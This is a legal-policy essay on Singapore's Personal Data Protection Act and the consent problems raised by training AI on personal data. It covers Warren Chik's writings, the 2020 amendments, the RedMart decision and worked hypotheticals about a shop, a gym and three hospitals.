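# Warren Chik on Consent and the Use of Personal Data for AI in Singapore

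## Singapore's data protection law and why machine learning strains consent

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose data about people they can identify. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the Act and issues guidelines on how to interpret it. Consent has been the Act's central requirement since Parliament passed it, according to the *ABLI FPF Consent Project Singapore Jurisdiction Report* (2022) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An organisation explains why it wants the data, the person agrees, and the organisation uses the data only for that purpose. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large stores of past records, is hard to fit into that sequence because the records are often collected years before anyone thinks of the model.

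Warren Chik joined the law school of Singapore Management University (SMU) in 2005, after working as a prosecutor and then State Counsel in the Attorney-General's Chambers. He has been an associate professor there since 2013 and was deputy director of its Centre for AI and Data Governance from 2019 to 2024, according to his curriculum vitae (Singapore Management University, 2026). In October 2012, thirteen days before the second reading of the Personal Data Protection Bill, he gave a paper on the bill in Athens. He then published an article on the same theme, *The Singapore Personal Data Protection Act and an assessment of future trends* (2013), and wrote *The Meaning and Scope of Personal Data* (2014) with Pang Keep Ying. His later work bears more directly on AI. It includes *Changes to the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act* (2020), an essay on the amending bill; *The reasonableness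 standard of compliance in the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act* (2022), an article on the Act's general standard of conduct; a response to a PDPC consultation on AI, which Allen, Chik and colleagues (2023) signed for the Centre; and *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), on personal data and false stories about real people.

### How the Act works by default

The statement of purpose in section 3 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, is a compromise. It acknowledges that people have a right to protect data about themselves, and that organisations need to use such data for purposes a reasonable person would find appropriate, and it gives neither priority.

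Under section 13, an organisation may not collect, use or disclose personal data unless the person consents, the law treats them as having consented, or the PDPA or another written law allows it without consent. Under section 14, a person consents to a particular purpose, and the consent is valid only if the organisation has told them what that purpose is. Section 20 requires the organisation to give this notice on or before collecting the data, and to tell the person about any new purpose before using the data for it. Section 18 limits the organisation to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate and, where the duty to notify applies, that it has told the person about.

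Two further rules stop consent from becoming a formality. A seller cannot make a purchase conditional on consent to more data use than the purchase reasonably needs. Customers may also withdraw consent at any time with reasonable notice, and the organisation must then stop using their data unless another legal ground permits it.

Section 4 of the PDPA exempts public agencies, which include ministries, tribunals and the statutory bodies that the minister names. In his 2020 essay, Chik explained that these agencies are subject to other rules, including the Public Sector (Governance) Act and the Official Secrets Act. He argued that those rules should be at least as strict as the PDPA, especially for health records and data about whom people meet. The argument about consent under the PDPA therefore applies to supermarkets, banks and charities, but not to a ministry that trains a model on citizens'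 files.

Chik said in April 2020, in SMU City Perspectives' *Using AI to manage personal data*, that the Act had no specific provision on AI. He had already asked lawmakers to take account of new ways of collecting data and new legitimate uses for it, in a newspaper commentary he wrote when the PDPC proposed amendments in 2017. Singapore Management University's *Honing personal data protection* (2017) summarises that commentary.

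### A shop with five years of purchase records

Suppose a shop sells groceries and household goods. For five years it has recorded the name and phone number of each member of its loyalty scheme, and what they bought and when. When members signed up, the shop told them it would use the data to credit points and arrange deliveries. It now wants to train a model on these records to predict what each member will buy next and which members are about to stop shopping there.

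The members agreed to the use of their data for points and deliveries, not for training a model. Section 15 treats some conduct as consent, but only for the purpose for which the person gave the data. This limits how far the shop could argue that people who give their details at a till have agreed to ordinary business uses of them. The High Court of Singapore illustrated the limit in *Piper, Martin v Singapore Kindness Movement* (2025) with an example from the PDPC's guidelines. A woman gives a taxi company her name and number to book a ride. The company may text her when the taxi arrives, but it may not use the number to sell her its limousine service. If that marketing falls outside the original purpose, training a predictive model on grocery purchases probably does too.

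The shop could have asked for more at the start only if it had known what to ask for. Yeong Zee Kin, then a senior official at the agency that serves as the PDPC, acknowledged in GovInsider's *Inside Singapore's vision for data and privacy*, an interview from before the 2020 amendments, that companies may be unable to list every future use of the data they collect. A customer would learn nothing from a notice broad enough to cover any use, and section 14 makes that information a condition of consent.

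The shop wants to use old data for a new purpose, so by default the Act requires it to go back to the members, tell them about the model and ask for their consent. Before it does, it should check whether it may still hold all the records. Section 25 requires an organisation to stop keeping personal data, or to remove what links the data to particular people, once keeping it no longer serves the original purpose and is no longer necessary for legal or business purposes. For a member who closed an account four years ago, that point may have passed, though "business purposes" is a broad phrase and the shop would no doubt rely on it to justify keeping the records.

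Removing the names would solve part of the problem, because the Act covers only data about an individual whom the organisation can identify, either from the data alone or by combining it with other information it has or is likely to get. A model that forecasts total demand for rice can probably do without names, but to score each member, the shop has to connect the score to a person.

The scores would raise a difficulty even if the original notice had been perfect. Suppose a member starts buying sugar-free food and a particular kind of foot cream, and the model marks her as probably diabetic, which she never told the shop. Under the Act, this is "derived personal data", which covers data that an organisation derives from other personal data about the individual "or another individual". The last phrase fits machine learning because the model's inference about her is based partly on the purchases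 of thousands of other people. The inference is personal data even if it is wrong, because the Act's definition covers data about an identifiable person "whether true or not". At sign-up, the customer can decide about facts she knows she is handing over, but she is in a poor position to consent to the use of a conclusion that does not exist yet and depends partly on what strangers buy.

Asking members for fresh consent also raises practical problems. If the scheme has 200,000 members and one in ten says yes, the shop may train on 20,000 records, which are unlikely to be a fair sample. A model that predicts which members are about to leave has to learn from those who have already left, and they are the least likely to open the shop's message. Seeking fresh consent therefore costs money and also makes the model worse. A milder version of the problem came up in Parliament in 2012, when Yaacob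 Ibrahim, the minister who brought in the bill, said in a speech quoted by the High Court that obtaining consent might not be practical in every situation. He was thinking of a patient registering at a clinic, where the purpose is obvious and asking again would be pointless, whereas the shop's purpose is not obvious to outsiders.

Yeong concluded that the law should change. He told GovInsider that without an update, express consent would limit the reuse of data "even when there is no adverse impact on individuals". His agency was also promoting "dynamic consent", in which a company asks users through a pop-up just before it shares their data, or gives them a dashboard of choices. This helps with uses that nobody could foresee when the data was collected. It does little for members who no longer use the app, and it doesn't help with sensors in public places, where, as Yeong noted, there is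 often no screen on which to ask.

A rule that stops the shop from using data for something its customers never agreed to may be working as Parliament intended. Whether the strain is a defect depends on what consent is for. If consent exists only to prevent harm, asking 200,000 people about a harmless stock forecast wastes everyone's time. But if it also gives people a say over their own information, a harmless use may still need consent, and section 3 does refer to a right. This defence of the rule is strongest for the health guess and weakest for the rice forecast, but it is hard to treat the two differently under a single consent rule because both models use the same records.

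### Profiling, trust and the unread notice

Chik discussed profiling at a conference the Centre held at SMU on 5 and 6 December 2019. According to Kareyst Lin's report for the university, he said that an AI system holds a person's name and address but also "forms its own knowledge of your identity". He gave the example of social media feeds, where an algorithm builds a profile of the user, which may be right or wrong, and chooses articles and links to suit it. Those choices affect how the user thinks. Chik said that AI can mould behaviour in this way and that many people are uneasy about it.

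This means that much of the danger arises after collection, when the system uses its picture of someone, whereas a consent form at sign-up deals with the collection itself. In the talk, Chik himself emphasized trust, arguing that people should not have to take AI on faith, as they would a religion, and that companies need to engage users on the issues because it is hard to trust what one does not know.

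Alvin See presented another paper on the same panel for Yip Man, who is also at SMU. Yip argued that most people do not read terms and conditions, so their consent is not genuine. She added that a contract binds only its parties, so if a platform passes data to an outside firm, the user cannot enforce the contract against that firm. The PDPA largely closes this second gap, because its duties fall on any private organisation that holds the data, with or without a contract, but it does not solve the problem of unread terms. If Yip is right about reading habits, Chik's engagement has to mean more than a longer notice.

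Nearly seven years later, people at a forum in Singapore were making the same complaint about a different technology. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, asked the audience in July 2026 how many of them read a privacy notice before clicking "I agree". Shepherdson (2026) writes in *Beyond “I Agree”* that very few hands seemed to go up. Shepherdson runs a data protection business, and a show of hands is less reliable than a survey, but the audience were privacy professionals, who should be more likely than most people to read these notices. Shepherdson's more useful point is about chatbots. If someone asking for help with a résumé mentions a gap in employment, the system may infer an illness, an approximate age or a wish to leave the current job. The shop knew its new purpose by the time it asked, but in an open-ended conversation neither the user nor the company can fully predict at the outset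 what the user will disclose or what the system will infer from it.

AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, make consent harder to rely on. After the festival in July 2026, Koek and Curatella (2026) reported in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* that such systems were straining notice and consent and pushing regulators towards accountability and human oversight. The PDPC still relies on notice. Its guidelines on generative AI, published at the festival, require a company that seeks consent for training to mention AI specifically, so a vague reference to developing new products is not enough.

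### The reasonableness test

The Act also sets a standard of reasonableness that applies whether or not consent is required. Under section 11(1), an organisation must consider, in meeting its duties, what a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Section 18 applies the same test to purposes, so a customer's consent does not justify a purpose that a reasonable person would find inappropriate. If an organisation relies on an exception to consent, section 20 generally releases it from the duty to notify, but section 18 still requires an appropriate purpose.

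Chik's 2022 article is about this test. He calls it "open-ended" and sees this as its merit, because the test can adapt as the scope and uses of personal data change, and so balance individuals' interest in protection against organisations' need for data. He examines how the test has worked across different obligations and forms of data, especially in relation to consent and purpose, and compares its objective and function with those of fair use in copyright law.

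Fair use allows someone to copy a protected work without the owner's permission if the use is fair. A court judges fairness from circumstances such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The comparison came naturally to Chik, who had published on copyright for years and had argued in 2008 that fair use should be a right and not merely a defence. *Copying Right in Copyright Law* (Tan and Lee, 2021) had also discussed fair use, computational data analysis and the PDPA in a single article. An open standard is attractive because legislators cannot list every future use of a photograph or a purchase record, and it lets someone decide about a new use when it arises.

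Fair use, however, takes the place of permission, while the PDPA requires a reasonable purpose in addition to consent or an exception. The shop's stock forecast could strike everyone as sensible and still breach section 13 if the shop had neither. The reasonableness test can therefore adjust the balance within the routes that the Act provides, but it cannot create a new route. Parliament had to amend the Act in 2020 to do that. Open standards also need decided cases to establish what they mean in practice. Copyright owners often have money at stake and sue, but most individuals with a data complaint are unlikely to have the funds, time or inclination to go to court, as Chik observed in 2020.

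The 2022 article also considers why the reasonableness test should stay independent of the concept of "personal data". The structure of the Act suggests one reason. Whether data are personal determines if the Act applies at all, which was Chik and Pang's starting point in 2014, while reasonableness governs what an organisation must do once the Act applies. If the two questions were merged, the shop could argue that its purchase records were not personal data because its use of them was harmless, and so avoid every duty under the Act, including consent.

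The *Piper* case, which did not involve AI, is some evidence that the open-ended standard does not leave each company to decide for itself what is reasonable. Martin Piper had complained to a charity, the Singapore Kindness Movement, about the co-founder of an affiliated group, and the charity gave her his name and email address. The District Judge thought it was for the charity to decide how to investigate. The High Court disagreed, because such deference would leave the standard with no force. It applied an objective test and found the disclosure unreasonable, since the complainant's identity did not matter to the investigation. It also quoted guidance in which the PDPC expects the standard to be "evolutionary" and suggests that organisations consider the individual's perspective, which is close to the flexibility that Chik describes. Piper still lost the appeal, because he could not show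 that the breach itself had directly caused him a loss for which the Act allows a claim.

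## Deemed consent and legitimate interests in the 2020 amendments

Singapore's Parliament passed the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020* on 2 November 2020, and most of it came into force on 1 February 2021. The Act created ways to use personal data lawfully that the reasonableness test could not provide.

The government had explained its reasons that May in a consultation paper, the Ministry of Communications and Information and PDPC's *Draft Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2020). The ministry and the PDPC shared Yeong's view that companies cannot foresee every use of data, and added that devices now gathered so much of it that asking for consent each time was often impractical. Many companies had fallen back on notices too long or vague for people to learn what they were agreeing to. The two bodies also argued that people deciding for themselves do not necessarily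 consider the wider public benefit, so their separate choices may turn out badly for society as a whole. This problem would remain even if everyone read every notice, and it is a reason to override some refusals as well as to make consent easier to get.

Hopland, Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna (2020), in *Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Act Shifts Away From a Consent-Centric Framework*, described the 2020 amendments as a move towards accountability and risk management. Bigg, Lee and Wong (2023) still called the PDPA "largely a consent-based regime". Both descriptions are fair, because section 13 still requires consent by default, but organisations now have more ways to satisfy that requirement or avoid it.

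### Sharing data to carry out a contract

Someone who orders a sofa expects the seller to give their address to a delivery firm. Section 15 now covers this as deemed consent by contractual necessity. When a customer provides data to enter into a contract, the law treats them as agreeing that the seller may pass it to a second organisation, which may use it and pass it on again. Each step must be reasonably necessary to conclude the contract. Similar provisions cover the performance of an existing contract, and a contract between the seller and another firm if the customer asked for it or a reasonable person would think it in the customer's interest.

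The chain can include any number of subcontractors, and data that customers gave before February 2021 can pass along it if the contract was still in force then. Any limit on disclosure in the customer's contract still binds the seller.

The shop does not have to assess harm, send a notice or offer an opt-out, so the only limit is that the disclosure must be "necessary". The shop could use this route to give addresses to a courier, but not to send five years of purchases to a firm that builds predictive models, because the points and the deliveries work without a model.

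### Telling people and waiting for objections

Deemed consent by notification, in section 15A, is meant for new uses of data. The organisation must first assess whether the use is likely to have an adverse effect on the individual. It must identify any such effect and take reasonable measures to remove it, make it less likely or lessen it. If it concludes that an adverse effect is still likely, it cannot rely on section 15A, however large the benefit.

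If the assessment finds no likely adverse effect on individuals, the organisation takes reasonable steps to tell them what it intends to do with their data, why, and how and by when they can object. The law treats anyone who has not objected by the deadline as having consented. The Act requires a "reasonable period" for objections but does not specify a number of days. People who miss the deadline can still withdraw consent under section 16.

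S Iswaran, the minister in charge of the bill, gave the example of a bank that wants to recognise customers by their voices. The bank would tell existing customers about the plan, give them time to opt out and provide a number to call with questions (Iswaran, 2020, *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading*).

Under section 15A, the shop can treat members who don't reply as having consented, which would let it use far more records. It had 20,000 when one member in ten replied to a request to opt in, but would have 180,000 if one in ten opted out. The shop would still have to show that it took reasonable steps to reach members, and an alert in an app that former members have deleted may not be enough. It would also have to assess whether the use is likely to have an adverse effect on members, which would be much easier to rule out for a forecast of rice sales than for a model that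 guesses who has diabetes.

### Legitimate interests

Under the legitimate interests exception, in Part 3 of the First Schedule, an organisation may collect, use or disclose personal data without consent if doing so is in its own or another person's legitimate interests and those interests outweigh any adverse effect on the individual. Before it starts, it must identify the likely adverse effects, take reasonable measures against them and assess whether the legitimate interests outweigh any that remain. It must also give individuals reasonable access to information about its collection, use or disclosure of the data. PDPC's *PDPA's Framework for the Collection, Use and Disclosure of Personal Data* (2021) includes the organisation's reliance on the exception in that information.

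Almost anything can count as a legitimate interest, which PDPC's *Assessment Checklist for Legitimate Interests Exception* (2021) explains as generally meaning any interests of the organisation or a third party. The protection for individuals therefore has to come from weighing the interest against the likely harm to them. Unlike under section 15A, a strong enough interest can outweigh a likely harm. Individuals can complain, but they cannot opt out by withdrawing consent, because the organisation does not rely on consent.

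The May 2020 draft was stricter. It required the benefit to the public, or to a section of the public, to outweigh the adverse effect. The enacted version does not require a public benefit, so an organisation's private interest can be enough. Iswaran still told Parliament that the "overall benefit" had to outweigh the remaining harm, which sounds closer to the draft than to the enacted version.

Organisations cannot use either section 15A or the general legitimate interests exception to send people marketing messages. The Schedule prohibits this for legitimate interests, and PDPC's *Personal Data Protection Regulations 2021* (2021) prohibit it for section 15A. Iswaran said that direct marketing would continue to need express consent. Contractual necessity has no such prohibition but hardly needs one, since a seller can deliver what a customer bought without advertising other products.

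### Who writes the assessment and who reads it

The organisation that wants the data writes the assessment. Under the Regulations, it must record the types and volume of data, the purpose and the method. For section 15A, it must also give its reasons for the length of the opt-out period. For legitimate interests, it must name the interest, say whose it is, identify the harm that remains after its precautions and explain why the interest outweighs that harm. It must keep a copy for as long as it relies on section 15A or legitimate interests.

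The organisation does not have to send its copy of the assessment to anyone. Iswaran told members in *Closing Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading* (2020) that the PDPC may ask for it. When the MP Joan Pereira suggested selective audits, he said the PDPC would concentrate on guidance, training and access to expertise. The PDPC may therefore not see an assessment until somebody has complained.

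An organisation can also ask the PDPC for advice beforehand. The PDPC's *Practical Guidance to an Organisation on the Application of Exceptions to Consent* responds to an organisation that held data from a public agency and wanted to share it with third parties. It could not get consent from some people because they were not at home or refused to open the door. Under an exception to consent, such a refusal does not settle whether the organisation may share the data. The PDPC told the organisation to start with the terms on which the agency had supplied the data. If those terms only described a purpose, such as outreach, they did not expressly confine the organisation to it.

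### Chik's essay of June 2020

Chik published his essay on 25 June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. He was working from the May draft, since the Parliament of Singapore's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2020) did not have its first reading until 5 October. He was writing about using personal data to control the virus, not to train AI, so his support for an exception that helps to stop infections does not necessarily extend to a company that wants a better model.

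Chik argued that people should still opt in by default. He thought organisations should rely on deemed consent only where asking was not practicable or might compromise measures to protect public health, and then only to restrict the spread of the virus. Parliament did not write that order of preference into the Act, and section 15A does not require a company to try opt-in first or explain why it would fail. The shop may therefore choose opt-out simply because it yields 180,000 records.

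He viewed legitimate interests more favourably. He thought contact tracing and isolation could "certainly fit the criteria", and he welcomed the duty to weigh an organisation's interest against the harm to the individual. The Act already had an exception for the "national interest", which he criticised as vague and undefined. The organisation decides for itself whether the national interest is at stake, and the person concerned can't challenge the use until they find out about it. An organisation that has to weigh the interests in writing must at least consider that person.

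Chik was wrong that "national interest" had no definition. Section 2, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, defines it to include defence, national and public security, essential services and international affairs, and this definition predates the 2020 amendments. His underlying complaint still holds because "includes" leaves the list open and the exception still requires no weighing. He was also praising the draft test, which still included public benefit, and might have liked the final version less.

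Chik wanted the same weighing test in the rules for government agencies, including the health and manpower ministries. Parliament made a smaller change, removing an exemption for private firms working on an agency's behalf but leaving the agencies outside the PDPA. Iswaran promised to keep the principles of the two regimes aligned where their policy aims were the same.

### Contact tracing through each route

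Singapore's best-known tracing tools were the TraceTogether phone app, an equivalent wearable device, and the SafeEntry digital check-in system. These were public systems, and Chik noted that the bill had no key amendments dealing with them. A hypothetical private case can show how the routes would work. In 2021, a gym logs who enters each studio and when. A member tests positive, and the gym wants to use the log to find and warn the people who were in the room.

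Contractual necessity would not help the gym much. It covers passing data to other organisations, so it would matter only if the gym hired a tracing firm. Members joined to exercise, and the gym can provide treadmills without tracing anyone. It could argue that a safe studio is part of the service, but this argument is weak, though not absurd. A guest may have no contract with the gym.

Notification could work if the gym had planned ahead. The opt-out period would have to end before the gym used the log for tracing, and a reasonable period could be too long once someone is ill. The gym would also have to find that tracing was unlikely to have an adverse effect. Chik pointed out that records of close contacts can reveal a relationship, a person's sexual orientation or a professional meeting, and a log showing that two members always arrive together is such a record. The gym could reduce the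 risk by warning people without naming the infected member and by deleting entries after a few weeks. If it still thought that serious distress was likely, it would have to stop. On Chik's view, the gym should instead ask members for consent at the front desk, which they pass on every visit, unless it has reason to think that refusals would make the tracing useless.

The legitimate interests exception fits best. Other members have an obvious interest in learning that they were exposed, and the exception covers the interests of "another person". The gym would write down the risks to privacy and employment, take the same precautions, explain why the warnings outweighed those risks, and publish what it was doing. The infected member could not opt out, which makes this route attractive for contact tracing, because one missing name can hide a whole group of contacts.

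But the gym might not need any of this. The Act separately allows an organisation to use data when necessary to respond to an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or safety, and to disclose data to a public agency when necessary in the public interest. Neither rule requires a written assessment. The safeguard that Chik welcomed therefore protects people only when an organisation relies on the exception that contains it, and in a pandemic an organisation will often be able to use an easier one. The general reasonableness test still applies, but the organisation doesn't have to write down its reasoning in advance.

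### The objection from power

In the debate on 2 November, Louis Chua, an opposition MP, welcomed the bill but objected that section 15A gave organisations the power to decide for themselves whether their plans had an adverse effect, and that they might not decide in the individual's favour (Chua, 2020, *PDPA Amendment Bill*). He gave the example of an online shop whose recommendations reach a customer with a compulsive buying disorder. He asked whether that counted as an adverse effect, and what a company could do about it in practice. He also suggested that some categories of data should always need express consent, as in Europe.

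Iswaran replied that an adverse effect generally meant physical harm, harassment, or serious alarm or distress. The compulsive shopper probably falls outside that, unless the resulting debt causes serious distress. A lost job offer or a higher price is not on the list either, though "generally" leaves some room for other harms. Chik's essay had raised a similar problem about data breaches. He thought that "significant harm" should ideally depend on a person's own circumstances, but expected organisations to judge it collectively. Organisations are likely to judge adverse effects collectively too, because a company with 200,000 customers writes one assessment for all of them, which is likely to overlook a customer with an unusual vulnerability.

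On the imbalance of power, the minister answered that consumers are not powerless, because they can choose whom to deal with, refuse or withdraw consent, and leave. That is a reasonable answer for people who know what is happening, but it does little for those who never saw the notice, and the people whose silence counts as agreement are bound to include some of them. Iswaran himself illustrated deemed consent with a joke. Eleven of the thirteen members who spoke had expressly supported the bill, and he said he assumed he had the "deemed consent" of the other two, one of whom was Chua.

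The better reply is that the PDPC can check a written assessment, and can order an organisation to stop using data or to destroy data it collected unlawfully. For intentional or negligent breaches since October 2022, it can also impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of an organisation's annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million, and up to S$1 million otherwise. In 2019, when the cap was lower, it investigated 185 cases and ordered 39 organisations to pay a total of S$1.7 million. A company that knows the regulator may read its assessment has some reason to write it honestly. Still, 185 investigations a year will reach only a small share of the organisations that can now write these assessments.

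### The RedMart decision

The PDPC first ruled on the legitimate interests exception in January 2023, according to Bigg and colleagues. The online grocer RedMart had been photographing the identity cards of people who delivered goods to its two warehouses. It wanted to deter food tampering and be able to investigate if something went wrong. RedMart had no notices at the checkpoints explaining why it took the photographs until the PDPC contacted it about a complaint made in May 2021.

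In PDPC's *RedMart Limited* (2023), Yeong Zee Kin, by then Deputy Commissioner, rejected several justifications. The drivers had not consented, because nobody had told them the purpose and they had to hand over their cards to do their jobs. The older form of deemed consent, which arises when people volunteer their data, did not apply because the drivers had no choice. The national interest exception did not apply because food security at one company's warehouses was not a matter of national interest. The exception for investigations did not apply either, because it covers only investigations already under way.

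RedMart succeeded when it relied on legitimate interests. It carried out an assessment on 22 July 2022, two weeks after the PDPC sent it a preliminary decision. It limited the photographs to visitors entering higher-risk areas, restricted access to the images and agreed to keep them for no more than a year. It rated the benefit "significant" and the adverse impact "low". The PDPC accepted legitimate interests as a basis for future collection, but found that RedMart's earlier collection had not complied with the Act on the grounds it had put forward. The PDPC imposed no fine and dropped the direction it had planned to issue.

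The case partly supports Iswaran, because a complaint led an official to examine the company's reasons and reject most of them. It also gives some support to Chua's objection. The Act requires the assessment before collection, but RedMart wrote its assessment more than a year after the complaint. RedMart considered the risk that the photographs would be leaked or misused. Those harms were serious enough, as Chua had told Parliament about the theft of data from 1.1 million RedMart accounts only days before the debate. But RedMart did not list having no choice about the photograph as an adverse effect, although that was the reason consent had failed.

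A driver who disagreed with the outcome would have had few ways to challenge it. The Act lets a complainant ask the PDPC to reconsider a direction, but the PDPC issued none here. To sue, the driver would have had to wait until the decision was final and then prove a direct loss, which Piper could not do. Chik's doubt that most people would go to court seems especially apt when the dispute is over a photograph of an identity card.

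## Training AI on personal data without asking for consent

RedMart could name the danger it was guarding against, but a company that trains a model often has a less specific aim, such as a better product. Parliament provided for such aims separately in the 2020 amendments, which added an exception for business improvement and rewrote an older one for research. An organisation that meets the conditions of either exception may use personal data without consent. It does not have to write the assessment required under the legitimate interests exception, tell the people concerned or offer them an opt-out.

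### Business improvement and research

The schedules on Singapore Statutes Online list four business improvement purposes. An organisation may use personal data to improve or develop goods and services, to improve or develop methods and processes, to learn about people's behaviour and preferences regarding what it sells, and to find or personalise products that may suit them. The exception applies only if the organisation cannot reasonably achieve the purpose without data that identifies individuals, and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. It does not cover using data to send marketing messages.

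Companies in the same corporate group may also share data for these purposes if a contract or binding corporate rules require the recipient to safeguard it. If the purpose is to study preferences or personalise products, the person whose data is shared must already be a customer of the company that supplies it and an existing or prospective customer of the company that receives it.

The shop with five years of purchase records can use this exception to predict what each member will buy next. Such predictions are a way of learning about preferences, and the shop can't make them without knowing who bought what. It no longer has to get consent from 200,000 members or count their silence as agreement. The rice forecast, although harmless, does not qualify, because the shop can make it from anonymised records. The model that predicts who is about to leave is a harder case. Learning why members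 leave is a permitted purpose, but the shop presumably wants to send them a voucher, and the exception doesn't cover that. The main obstacle to the guess about diabetes is that a reasonable person might not think it appropriate for a grocer to make one.

The research exception applies only if the organisation cannot reasonably do the research without identifiable data and there is "a clear public benefit" to using it. The organisation may not use the results to make any decision that affects the individual, or publish them in a form that identifies the individual. If it wants to disclose the data to someone else, asking for consent must also be impracticable. The PDPC associates this exception with early or exploratory work that may have no immediate application, and the business improvement exception with products closer to market. The research exception covers only use and disclosure, so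 an organisation cannot rely on it to collect new data from people.

### What the 2023 submission argued

In July 2023 the regulator, the PDPC, consulted on its draft *Proposed Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI* (2023), which explained how both exceptions might apply to machine learning. Allen, Chik and Gamper (2023) replied in *PDPC's Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data*. Jason Grant Allen, the director of SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance, collated the response with Chik. Florian Gamper led the drafting, and Josh Lee Kok Thong commented on the substance. All four signed it as a joint view, so readers can't tell which arguments came from Chik.

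The four based their case on the difference between development, which means building and training a system, and deployment, which means using it on or for people. They thought privacy mattered far more in deployment. They saw no data protection problem in development as long as the developer kept the data safe from misuse, and they worried more about a few companies monopolising data. Training is meant to find correlations that hold outside the training set, so any one person's record makes little difference. They quoted a study for the European Parliament, which found that including someone's data in a large training set is unlikely to affect that person much. The same passage warns that the record exposes the person to misuse unless the developer anonymises or deletes it once the model exists.

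Allen and colleagues welcomed the business improvement exception and thought it wide enough to cover a large language model. They asked the PDPC to confirm this, in case someone argued that such a model was only an algorithm and not a product or a process. They also asked for a clear example of development, and suggested a messaging app that trains a language model on its users' messages.

Their main complaint was that the exception applies only within a corporate group. The companies with the most data are often not AI specialists. A company that sells rides, meals and payments through a "super app" has a lot of data about its customers, but a start-up that is better at building models cannot access it. The exception could entrench large incumbents because they can train models in-house.

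That describes the exception accurately, but it is a weaker argument for relaxing the law. A looser rule would allow organisations to share data without requiring them to, so it would mostly help those that already want to cooperate. A super app has little reason to give data about its customers' journeys to a future competitor.

The research exception does apply across unrelated companies, but the four found its public benefit condition unclear. The draft counted the potential for innovation in products that improve the quality of life as a public benefit. The four wrote that almost any product could pass that test, except something like a more addictive cigarette. On some views, a company's profits alone would count because they support its owners and workers. A reading that broad might defeat Parliament's intention. They asked whether a Singapore developer similar to OpenAI, a non-profit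 with a for-profit subsidiary and a mission to benefit humanity, would qualify. They proposed no test and admitted that guidance would be extremely difficult to write.

They therefore preferred the legitimate interests exception, which is not limited to use within a corporate group and does not require a public benefit. If training itself has no adverse effect, the developer's interest should normally outweigh any harm, but the developer must still guard against misuse.

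They also proposed a bolder reading of the reasonableness test in section 11, under which a developer could train on personal data if the risk of misuse was so small that a reasonable person would accept it. They acknowledged that training would then "largely be outside the scope of the PDPA". That is a very broad reading of section 11, which cannot substitute for consent or an exception. The business improvement exception is evidence against it. That exception already requires a use that a reasonable person would find appropriate, and its further conditions would be pointless if reasonableness were enough.

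The four preferred that Parliament write a new exemption allowing developers to train AI on personal data without consent. It would define an AI system and what counts as training, and set conditions. They thought a duty to notify people might still be worthwhile to build public trust.

### Three hospitals and one model

Allen and colleagues gave the example of hospitals from different corporate groups that want to train a system together, but did not say what the system would do. Suppose three private hospitals want a model that spots a rare cancer on scans, and none of them has enough cases to train it alone. The hospitals would first have to check the rules for their sector, because the regulator, the PDPC, confirmed in its *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024) that the PDPA does not override sector rules.

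Under the business improvement exception, each hospital could train a model on its own scans to improve its own diagnoses, but it could not send identifiable scans to the other two. Federated learning may offer a way round this restriction. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own premises and shares only the resulting numerical adjustments. This works legally only if the adjustments do not reveal anything about identifiable patients.

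The research exception looks more promising, since a better cancer test has an obvious public benefit. PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI* (2024) give precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the patient, as an example of research with public benefit. The hospitals would have to explain why anonymised scans would not be enough. Asking for consent would also have to be impracticable, which is easier to argue for a patient scanned ten years ago than for one who comes in every month.

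The condition about decisions may be harder to meet than the one about public benefit, though the 2023 response does not discuss it. Cancer patients return for further scans, and if a hospital trains the model on a woman's first scan and then uses it to read her second, the hospital is arguably using the results of the research to make a decision that affects her. The hospital could answer that the decision rests on her new scan and on patterns from thousands of other people. That answer is fair, but relying on it is uncomfortable when the purpose of the research is to treat patients. The hospitals could exclude returning patients from the training data, but they would lose some of the most informative cases.

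The legitimate interests exception would let the hospitals both disclose and use the scans, and future patients' interest in a better diagnosis would count as a legitimate interest. Each hospital would have to write the usual assessment, and the patients could not opt out. Section 11 alone could not authorise the sharing.

So the hospitals may already have a lawful route, the one the four favoured. Their example is a good reason for the PDPC to say clearly that legitimate interests can cover joint training, but a weaker reason to create a new exemption, unless the hospitals' lawyers are too nervous to rely on a balancing test that nobody has applied to training.

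### Whether training is harmless

Much of this depends on the premise that training does not in itself hurt the people in the data. The best-known objection is that a language model memorises some passages while learning to predict the next word. Someone who types the beginning of such a passage may then get the rest, including a name or an email address.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, an adjustable number inside the model. Once the training data exceeds that capacity, the model memorises less of each item and relies more on general patterns. This supports the premise for an ordinary record in an enormous dataset, but less so for one in a small dataset. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold roughly 450 megabytes, ample room for the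 written notes of a few thousand cancer patients. The estimate is for text, and a model that analyses scans may behave differently.

In experiments for *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that adding some people's personal details to the training data increased the memorisation of other people's by up to about 7.5 times. Removing details could also cause a model to memorise different ones. This weakens the argument that a single record makes little difference, because a record can change what the model reveals about somebody else. It also complicates consent, because a patient who agrees to training may expose another who agreed on the understanding that the risk was low, and a patient who refuses does not necessarily make anyone safer.

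European regulators have considered whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, so merely storing such a model is not processing under European law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), concluding that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A regulator can treat a model as anonymous only if it finds an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries. The Board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing a model, depending on the circumstances.

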